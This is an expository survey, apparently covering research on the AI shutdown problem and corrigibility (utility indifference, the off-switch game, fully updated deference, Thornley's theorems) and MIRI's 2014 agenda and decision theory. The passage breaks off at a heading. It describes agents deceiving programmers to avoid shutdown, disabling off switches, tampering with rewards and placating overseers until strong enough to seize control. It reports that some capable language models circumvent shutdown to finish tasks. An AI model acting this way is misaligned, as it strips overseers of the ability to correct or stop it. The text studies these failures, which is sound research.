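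Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 by N, and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half. For a cost of 1, the agent can deceive them, which reduces the probability to 0.1, or provoke them, which raises it to 0.9. Its expected utilities are:

| Points for shutting down | Do neither | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

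If an agent values shutting down too little, it deceives its programmers to avoid being shut down. If it values shutting down too much, it provokes them into shutting it down, and it might do something terrible to make them press the shutdown button if it cannot press the button itself. To avoid both problems, the agent must value shutting down about as much as continuing to run. Nobody can set that value in advance because the value of continuing changes, as when an agent wins a lottery and suddenly has much more to lose from a shutdown.

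Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the number automatically. In the paper's version, a compensation term, f, depends on the agent's first action, a:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

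Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10, and that shutting down is worth 1 by S. The compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If deceiving the programmers lowers the value of carrying on to 9, the compensation falls to 8, and the agent gets 9 in either case. Deception therefore leaves the agent worse off, and so does provocation. After someone presses the button, the agent cannot change the compensation, so it does whatever scores best by S, which is to shut down.

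### Why indifference fails

Soares and colleagues proved that, before anyone presses the button, this agent acts exactly like one that pursues N and believes nobody will ever press it. This causes two serious failures.

One concerns successors. Suppose the agent is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the stop signal would lower N by 0.01. If the agent includes the signal, N is worth 9.99 and S is worth 1, so the compensation is 8.99 and the total is 9.99. If it leaves the signal out, the machines will keep running after the button is pressed, and S is worth minus a million. The compensation then rises to 1,000,010 and the total is 10. The agent therefore leaves the signal out, and would do so no matter how small the gain in N or how terrible the consequences. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *utility indifference*, discusses an earlier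 version of the formula and offers a rule of thumb: never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. Because f subtracts S, it compensates the agent for any damage the agent does to S.

Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but his agent still acts as if it held false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles. Soares and colleagues thought the problem was not only in the formula. An agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximiser until somebody presses the button cannot also use resources to keep the button working. Designers also cannot simply tell it to protect the button above all else, since it might then use all its resources to check the button repeatedly.

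The other failure comes from how the formula computes expectations. Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula scores this action by the expected value of N given that the button is not pressed, and with the arm in place this happens only after heads. Building the arm therefore scores 10, so the agent builds it. The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad news as if it prevented the bad news. In a richer setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown after every bad result. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

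Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. After tails, the agent would then be compensated with what it would have received if the coin had still landed tails but nobody had pressed the button, which is nothing. The arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. They left the details to future work and had no comparable suggestion for the failure on successors.

They also pointed out that S is hard to write down. An agent in the middle of a construction project might endanger bystanders if it dropped the controls at once. If it first had to dispose of its dangerous materials, it would have to stay partly active and could misread its instructions. They concluded that perhaps no simple combination of N and S would be enough, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Their theorems cover one family of formulas and leave that wider question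 open.

### The off-switch game

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included the AI researcher Stuart Russell returned to the idea of an uncertain agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) dropped the assumption that the machine has a goal of its own. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. The robot has a plan that would give her a utility u, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

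Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, she lets the good plan proceed and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 7. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because a press tells it that the plan was bad. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(u) × u] − max(E[u], 0)

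where π(u) is the probability that she lets a plan of value u proceed. If she is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

The incentive depends on her judgement and on the robot's doubt. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e in this example, and the robot prefers to act at once when e exceeds 0.3. If it is certain that its plan is worth 10, any chance of a wrong decision is enough to make it bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that

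Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to let the plan proceed as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, as long as her decisions track the plan's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

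Designers cannot simply make the robot very uncertain, because it would then have no idea which plan to propose, and this problem gets worse as the number of possible plans grows. The result also assumes that the robot and the human know the same things about the world, apart from her preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later generalisation by Garber and colleagues, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

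In the game, the robot tries to maximise the human's utility, and its beliefs about that utility are sound. Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programming error breaks this assumption, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI funded. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that learns a human's goal while pursuing it.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot read −50 as 54, so it takes the risky action whatever she advises. The robot therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers its average score by 2.5, more than all the other games can add. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects 54 and ignores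 the switch.

Carey then tried a series of patches:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can advise the safe action and shut down a robot that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, the faulty robot does so, because it knows that people sometimes press switches by mistake. The expected loss returns.
- If the programmers give it a large reward for shutting down, the working robot shuts down too and does nothing useful.
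- If they compensate it for the shutdown, as utility indifference requires, the result depends on trifles. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it slightly more than going near it, and avoids the switch if it can reuse the parts for a slight gain.

A defender of value learning could answer that Carey's robot fails because it is too confident, never considering that its reward function might contain an error. Carey replied that reasoning about every possible world and value function is intractable, so any real system will use shortcuts that fail to account for some errors. He argued that an off switch is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it should not depend on the whole system being correct. He wanted a small, verified module that could override the rest of the system, and a value learner with no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to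 keep it. He thought designers could probably describe such a system within the Berkeley framework, so his objection was to relying on uncertainty alone.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the programmers make no error of this kind. In *updated deference*, an article from about 2017, he called it the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a machine has narrowed the right goal down to two candidates, which it thinks equally likely. Pursuing the correct one is worth 100, and pursuing the other is worth nothing, so the machine expects 50 if it guesses. If people left to themselves would achieve 60 by the correct goal, the machine does better by letting them switch it off than by guessing. But it does better still if it stays on, learns which goal is correct by studying people, and then pursues that goal for 100. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult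 people, but it can consult them without letting them switch it off.

Yudkowsky considered making the goal impossible for the machine to learn, but this would remove its reason to defer to people. The machine defers only if it believes that what people do is a good guide to the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could settle which goal was right, the machine would average over the remaining candidates and behave as if it had one fixed goal. He added that a sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee where its learning would lead and might resist shutdown from the beginning.

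*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on this kind of learning. Suppose a robot starts out thinking goals A and B are equally likely, then sees the human take an action that is the best one for A and one of three equally good actions for B. The robot can become only 75 per cent sure of A, however rational the human is. This limit does not restore the reason to defer, because Yudkowsky's point about averaging applies if the robot has nothing more to learn.

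Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that the robot in their game learns only from whether the human presses the off switch, and that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do.

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explained the dispute using the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While the machine does not know the colour, it has some reason to let people take over, since their universe would contain plenty of it. But it has a better reason to ask them for the colour and then carry on. Russell and Yudkowsky both responded.

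Russell objected that learning human values is easier than writing them down. He argued that someone who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write an algorithm that finds it, and nobody would say the algorithm just moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said nobody knows such a rule, and if the rule is wrong, the machine will extract what it needs from people and then pursue the wrong goal. Russell also maintained that, for the reasons in the original paper, the machine would let people switch it off in the end, because it starts from weak assumptions about what they want and gradually converges.

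They disagreed mainly about what the machine would end up learning. If its starting assumptions allow for what people really want and connect it correctly to their behaviour, its goals will eventually match theirs and it will stop when stopping is best. Yudkowsky accepted this, but he called such a machine a finished, aligned AI that no longer needs an off switch. If the starting assumptions are wrong, the learning converges on something else, and the off-switch theorem no longer gives the machine a reason to stop. His argument is sound on this point, but it does not show that every machine will learn quickly enough for the problem to arise before people have found and corrected the error.

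### Theorems and proposals since 2024

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more general theorem in 2024. Thorstad (2026) sets it out in order to criticise it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop it being pressed, or press it. Thornley makes five fairly standard assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, such as that its preferences are transitive. He also assumes that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

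The philosopher David Thorstad accepted Thornley's theorem but questioned what follows from it. He argued that a request to stop is evidence that something is badly wrong, and that an agent that cares about human preferences may also dislike defying a request. He compared such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This is a good answer if the agent cares enough about what people want, but MIRI wanted corrigibility for agents with the wrong goals, which may not. Thorstad replied that an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley's theorem does not rule this out.

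Thornley's own solution is an agent with incomplete preferences. It can prefer one outcome to another only if both last the same length of time, so it has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this. If it gives the same score to two coins in a short life and two coins in a long one, it gives a higher score to three coins in the long life. Thornley's agent still has no preference between two coins in the short life and three in the long one. His theorem therefore does not imply that the agent has a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

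Thornley and his collaborators trained simple agents to behave in this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They measured neutrality by the formula

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where l runs over the possible lengths of the game. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer scores 0. They also measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

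Thorstad pointed out a drawback that the usefulness measure doesn't capture. If a game lasts two steps and the button adds three more, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent does so only half the time, and would do so no more often if the extra steps offered a million coins. Thornley's group knew about this drawback and regarded it as a compromise. The compromise is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it mattered, which Thorstad thinks nobody has shown. He reports that tests on current language models have found that some of the most capable ones will circumvent a shutdown to finish a task, although clearer instructions greatly reduce this and sometimes eliminate it.

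Others have continued to use utility functions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every setting of a certain class. In these settings, the agent can either shut down and earn nothing afterward, or tamper with its reward and earn more than twice the ordinary maximum from then on. He proposed several utility functions in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a loss in a higher-priority one. According to *The Oversight Game*, his framework provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without making the agent uncertain about human preferences.

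*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure that turns any goal into one that accepts updates. It meets the requirements that an agent shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button, and otherwise pursue its goal, and an extension deals with successors. Unlike the off-switch game, the procedure does not require the agent to already be aiming at a human's utility. Carey and Tom Everitt had already added two requirements in 2023, that a corrigible system should keep people well enough informed to know when to shut it down and that its shutdown should cause no harm.

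In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued instead that designers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal could conflict with it. He hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would help its makers find and repair what was missing. Paul Christiano had earlier argued that corrigibility is a broad basin, meaning that an agent near it will tend to move closer under training that rewards deference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that no result yet shows whether training pushes agents towards this basin or towards guarding their goals, and it still considers designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction an unsolved problem.

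## The 2014 research agenda and the case for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which appeared on 23 December. Trusting a successor and accepting correction were two of the problems it listed. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the agenda along with six supporting papers, one for each topic. MIRI later revised the agenda and added "Agent Foundations" to its title.

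Both versions use the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and both divide the work of building one into three challenges. Designers must create an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. They must give it beneficial goals. And they must make sure that it cooperates while they correct the mistakes that its early versions are bound to contain. The research topics are spread unevenly:

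| Challenge | Topics | Problems stated |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that reliably pursues its goals | Realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | 8 technical |
| An agent that tolerates its designers' errors | Corrigibility and related work | 3 technical |
| Beneficial goals | Value learning | 3 technical, 1 philosophical |

The top row is what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein explained its size by saying that reliability raised the most questions on which researchers could make progress at the time. They also called a solution to value learning "vital" and added that a reliable agent is not beneficial unless its goals are good.

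In 2014, MIRI's researchers claimed that reliability was more tractable than value learning, but they never claimed that it was harder. They also claimed that some theory must come before anyone builds a superintelligent system, which leaves open whether it must come before work on values. They came closest to that stronger claim when they described the search for a reliable agent as the search for a design that is "alignable in the first place". A perfect statement of human values is useless if nobody can make an agent pursue any goal reliably. But a reliable agent without good goals is also useless, or worse, so this dependence does not settle which to study first.

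### Four tests for choosing a problem

Soares and Fallenstein applied four tests to candidate topics. A topic should be tractable, with concrete open problems that researchers can start on immediately. It should be uncrowded, so that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it anyway. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out because many researchers already studied it. A topic should also be focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones. Finally, it should be work that people cannot safely hand over to the AI systems that come before superintelligence.

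They expected such systems to do much of the research. An AI with poor vision has a reason to improve its vision, whatever its goals, so its designers could leave computer vision to it. The designers could not leave error tolerance to a system that had a reason to deceive them. People can hand over some other tasks only once they understand them. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations of ideal reasoning from evidence. Without that theory, they could only ask it to find good ways of revising its confidence in things, and would hardly know what they were asking for.

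Tractability counts against much of value learning, although Soares and Fallenstein did not put it through the tests one by one. They thought it "difficult if not impossible" to start most of the work of aligning a real system before anyone had a design for one, whereas a theory of ideal reasoning needs no design. Parts of the value problem, such as how to act when unsure what is right, were also still philosophical questions that nobody could state mathematically.

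Value learning does somewhat worse on the last test too, because an intelligent system could help with it. With a little knowledge of psychology, the system could infer that people care more about whether the human-shaped things around them are human than about whether there is a breeze. Bostrom had proposed going further and asking the machine to work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein considered whether designers could hand over decision theory in the same way. They concluded that people did not yet know enough even for this indirect approach, because designers would first need to understand the obstacles well enough to trust the system doing the work.

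Value learning meets the test of focus better than theories of decisions or uncertainty do, because a good theory of either helps anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought their topics sounded like general AI research. They replied that the theory would help the designers of aligned systems most, because it is easier to design a trustworthy shortcut after working out what it should approximate. This is a reason to want the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is focused in the sense they had defined. When Soares listed his filters again in 2015, he kept the other three and dropped focus.

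All four tests help a small team decide where to work next. A question too confused to state will fail the tractability test however important it is, and the hardest questions are often the most confused. The eight problems in the top row are therefore weak evidence that MIRI had come to see values as the easier part.

### Chess before Shannon

Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory must come before construction, using an example from circuit design. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio waves. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find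 much stranger solutions, so they concluded that good test results would not be enough. Its designers would also need to know exactly what problem the system was solving and why this system could be expected to solve it. Work on describing the problem can start before there is a system to explain.

Yudkowsky had already used chess to defend his work on self-modification, and Soares and Fallenstein added a historical example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe argued that gears could carry out the calculations in Charles Babbage's machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. He was right that the Turk was a hoax, but he wrongly concluded that no machine could play chess.

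In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards. A position is a win for the player whose turn it is if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. No computer can finish the list, and it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue. But a programmer who understands the list knows what a practical program estimates when it stops early and guesses who is ahead. Poe did not have the idea of a tree of possible games, so he could not have started to write such a program. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess.

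Chess is a favourable case, because it had exact rules and an exact definition of winning long before Shannon. For general intelligence, most of the work is finding the definition. Soares argued in 2015 that people have a good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance. He cited Shannon, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, but did not count the attempts that failed.

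Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice often comes before theory, and this was why they thought the work was urgent. Ordinary methods of reasoning about the effects of actions go wrong in some cases, such as when an agent faces a copy of itself, but they may be good enough to build a machine smarter than its makers. Researchers might then reach superintelligence with methods that worked for reasons they did not understand, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that anyone could align the result. Their revised version refers to "theoretical prerequisites" for aligned systems beyond those for misaligned ones.

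The case for theory depends on both a forecast and a claim about safety. The forecast was that poorly understood methods could achieve a great deal, and neural networks have since confirmed it. The safety claim was that such systems could hardly be made safe, and it is supported only by the circuit board, the chess analogy and a general distrust of intuition.

In the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong post that presented the report, readers disputed the claim about safety. One doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. Another pointed out that engineers who knew the relevant physics still had to experiment to build longer bridges and better aircraft. Soares agreed that practical work was necessary before and after the theory, but he did not think the AI systems of the time were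 close enough to general intelligence for safety research on them to be useful later.

Mark Friedenbach, another commenter, objected that there might be nothing for theory to describe. He argued that human intelligence is a large, changing collection of learned shortcuts, and compared the search for an ideal behind it to the search for El Dorado. Soares replied with an example of two people who each propose to build a chess machine. One reasons that people are machines too, so his machine will play chess if he adds enough gears. The other explains the tree of possible moves. Soares trusted the second person more, and thought existing plans for general AI resembled the first person's. He granted that adding gears might eventually produce intelligence, as evolution had, but thought the result would probably be dangerous. He and Friedenbach agreed on a good deal, but Friedenbach thought a system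 modelled on human thought would be easier to teach human values, while Soares expected it to have its own tangle of desires and to hide them.

### What a computer the size of Jupiter could not do

In *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), posted in July under his LessWrong username, Soares explained that MIRI's researchers found their problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. It may make the diamond in any way and take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares said that nobody knew how to write the program.

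He divided the open problems of AI into those researchers could solve with unlimited computing power and those they could not solve even then. He put computer vision in the first group, since a program could learn to answer questions about pictures by trying every possible explanation of the scores it received. Most of the field worked on making such solutions practical, while MIRI worked on the second group.

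The idealised methods that Soares had in mind descend from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. Solomonoff imagined a reasoner that sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and must predict the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the sequence. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, so the reasoner favours simple explanations. The probability of a sequence x is

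P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x. Suppose the reasoner has seen 0101, and that only two programs fit. A program of 10 bits prints 01 over and over, and a program of 14 bits prints 0101 followed by ones. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the reasoner gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, to the next digit being 0. If a 1 appears instead, it discards the shorter program. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

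In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to a reasoner that acts. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives a signal at each step, part of which is a reward, and then sends a signal back that may affect what happens next. In simplified form, it chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward if the world is q and the agent follows the plan)

where q runs over the programs that fit everything the agent has seen. No real computer could work out this sum, but it gives an exact answer to the question of what an agent should do to earn reward in an unknown world. Hutter and Shane Legg turned it into a measure of intelligence, and MIRI noted that the founders of the AI company DeepMind regarded the completion of Legg's thesis as a sign that the time had come to work on general AI. Soares and Fallenstein admired the measure too, and thought that it left out two things that an aligned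 agent would need.

AIXI stands outside its world and exchanges signals with it. A real agent is part of the world and runs on hardware that can be damaged, but AIXI has no natural way to represent that a falling weight could end its reasoning. Solomonoff's reasoner may treat any program as a possible world, but an agent inside the world should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein called the search for a suitable theory naturalized induction. The theory would have to define which worlds contain a given algorithm, how to favour the simpler ones, and how to score the agent's performance. An agent inside its world is also too small to work out everything its hypotheses imply, which is one reason the agenda includes logical uncertainty.

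The other omission is what the reward signal is supposed to measure, since AIXI maximizes only the signal itself. This is why Soares specified an indestructible box to score his picture-answering program. If the program could open the box, its highest-scoring plan would probably be to rewire it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that punishing an agent for trying to take control of the signal would only teach it to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

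### Finding diamond in a model of the world

An agent built to make diamond needs a goal about the world, not just about its sensor readings. It must model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and work out how much diamond each outcome contains. Solomonoff induction doesn't help with the last step, because its programs predict sensor readings, and nothing in the method identifies which part of a program, if any, represents a carbon atom.

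Diamond can be defined briefly and exactly as carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's first model is a list of atoms and their bonds, and its programmers write a function that counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then discovers a model that predicts better, made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later one made of quantum fields. Neither has an entry for carbon. The function might return zero for every possible future, which would give the agent no reason to prefer any plan. It might also pick out some accidental pattern in the new model, and the agent would then fill the universe with that pattern.

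Soares and Fallenstein called this the ontology identification problem, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a description. An agent whose goal is stated in one ontology and whose model of the world uses another must find the things that the goal refers to. People somehow manage this. They learn that rocks and other people are made of atoms, and then that atoms have parts, but go on caring about the same rocks and people. Soares wanted an algorithm that builds models with several levels like these, but he knew of none, even for a computer with unlimited power.

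The diamond example gives the best reason for starting with world-models. Diamond is a simple goal, and there is no moral disagreement about what it is. Designers who could not make an agent's goal refer to diamond could not make it refer to happy people either, however well they understood happiness. A machine that carried out coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, would also have to find people in its model of the world before it could extrapolate their wishes. Ontology identification is therefore as much a part of value specification as of reliability. It resembles what Yudkowsky called the hard part in 2004, designing a framework for the goal that would not accidentally lead to disaster. The agenda's division into topics makes MIRI's turn away from values look sharper than it was.

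Soares's thought experiment drew two objections on LessWrong. In one, Jacob Cannell argued that using diamond as the goal didn't simplify the problem. He saw diamond as a pattern in a human mind that depends on the rest of that mind's model of the world, so programmers would have to copy much of the model into the machine, and might as well then give it a better goal. Cannell overstated his case, since a chemist can define diamond without describing a mind. But he was right that the definition is useless without a link to the agent's model, and nobody had shown that the link would be much simpler for diamond than for other things.

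Cannell also suspected that unlimited computing power could make a problem harder to think about. Soares replied that one can always leave the extra power unused. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, answered that assuming unlimited power might still lead researchers to look in the wrong place. He argued that AIXI can use a single true model in place of all others, while a real system would keep several models of different detail, switch between them, and build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had at the higher level. Such a system would still have to map the right arrangement of particles to its idea of a carbon atom. But Sotala thought that anyone building a general AI would have to solve this, and that machine learning experiments were the best way to do so. If he was right, the problem fails MIRI's own test, which requires that ordinary research be unlikely to solve it.

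Soares defended the search for principles with an example from the history of AI. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from databases of hand-written rules, and their builders could have concluded that nothing better was possible in an uncertain world. Then Judea Pearl and others developed graphical models, which represent probabilities in a network and replaced many improvised rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere.

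In his comment about expert systems, Soares had also imagined asking a programmer from the future how his AI models the world. He expected the programmer to explain the algorithm and walk him through how the system discovered general relativity, rather than say he didn't know because he had just trained a big neural network for a long time. Developers of today's large networks would mostly have to say they don't know. That counts against Soares's expectation that missing concepts would hold up progress, but it does not lessen the worry about unexplained systems.

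### What the agenda asked about values

About two pages near the end of the agenda cover value learning. Soares and Fallenstein made the same point as Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, using the example of a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Such a system may well understand its makers' intentions without caring about them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not disapprove of contraceptives for that reason.

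They agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could write those intentions out. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in pictures either, but a program can learn to do so from examples, and they hoped that a machine could learn values in a similar way. They stated three technical problems:

- The examples have to be about something. If the programmers label parts of the agent's model of the world, the labels may become meaningless when the model changes. If they label observations, the agent has to work out which objects the labels refer to. Either way, the agent needs the multi-level models that the diamond example calls for.
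- The examples will leave things out. A training set of happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad may lead the machine to build simple animatronic figures that look happy, which is close to the fate that Yudkowsky had predicted for Hibbard's proposal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to notice what its examples failed to settle, such as whether the smiling things must be human, and to ask its operators.
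- The system needs a model of its operators from which it can extract their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person is maximising some reward and works out what it is, was a good start. But the model also had to allow for becoming arbitrarily accurate, and had to show the operators as part of the larger world.

The labels on the examples and the model of the operators both depend on the theory of world-models. Soares and Fallenstein said that the remaining problem, gaps in the examples, was not unique to value learning but was especially important there.

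In 2004, Yudkowsky's thinking had centred on the philosophical problem of what to do when the operators themselves don't know what is right. The 2014 agenda gave this problem one paragraph. It mentioned Bostrom's suggestion of consulting wiser versions of the operators and a sketch by Christiano of how to define a person's considered judgement. The agenda also warned that total control over a superintelligent system would give very few people unprecedented power, and then left the ethics aside.

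### How the wording changed

The revision kept the topics and technical problems but weakened the claims. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that in safety-critical work it was crucial "that the theory come first". In the revision, only "certain theoretical insights" had to come first. The revision also changed "drastically" to "markedly" in the claim that solving the idealised problems would make aligned systems drastically easier to design. The original opened by calling it clear that AI would one day match or exceed human intelligence, barring catastrophe, and the revision made this conditional on continued progress.

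The revision made one claim stronger. The original introduction summed up the case by saying that theoretical research could begin at once and would make aligned systems easier to design. The revision kept a version of this claim but put the phrase about theoretical prerequisites in front of it, which presents the research as necessary rather than just helpful. The revised agenda gives no new argument for this change and relies on the same chess analogy and the same fear of methods that work for unknown reasons.

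The original also had a short section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", which answered that any work done in advance runs this risk and that the alternative was to try to produce all the theory at the last minute. The next section, on why to start so early, attributed reluctance to a bias, the fear of wasted effort. The revision dropped the section on irrelevance and the remark about bias. It conceded in a sentence that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, but maintained that making no preparations would be much riskier. It added that it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems.

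In July 2016, MIRI explained that it had changed the title because it was about to start a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and needed to distinguish the two.

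## Decision theory and logical counterfactuals, 2013 to 2017

MIRI's 2014 agenda placed decision theory among four topics under reliable agents. In the usual decision rule, an agent lists its available actions, works out what would happen after each one, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody had properly defined the second step.

If the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, it will take exactly one action, which follows from its code and inputs just as 12 follows from 7 + 5. To rate any other action, the agent must work out what would happen if the program gave an output that it does not give. A statement about such a case is a logical counterfactual. It describes a world that contradicts itself, like one in which 7 + 5 is 13, whereas an ordinary counterfactual, such as what would have happened if it had rained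 yesterday, describes a world that might have existed.

People might be able to build a machine smarter than themselves without the missing definition, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that such a machine could make systematically bad choices even if its goals were good.

### Playing against a copy

Philosophers have two main theories of choice. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good an outcome one would expect after learning that the agent had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

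Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrated the weakness of evidential decision theory with a program that trades shares. The program assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. His message explains all this. An evidential agent pays because paying would be good evidence that there was no scandal, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. It loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

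For the causal theory they used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. Here an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and its scores are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent cannot affect what its copy does, so it assigns a fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. Its expected score is then 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and each scores 1. An agent can instead treat its choice as the output of an algorithm that both copies run. Both then score 2 if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so the agent cooperates, even though it doesn't care about its copy's score.

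Many decision theorists think that defecting is rational even here, because defecting always scores more than cooperating against the same move. Soares and Fallenstein replied that this reasoning relies on impossible cases in which identical programs behave differently. The problem also does not require an exact copy. They imagined an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings and can predict its choice 90 per cent of the time. If the programmers do whatever they predict the AI will do, the AI's expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

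### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

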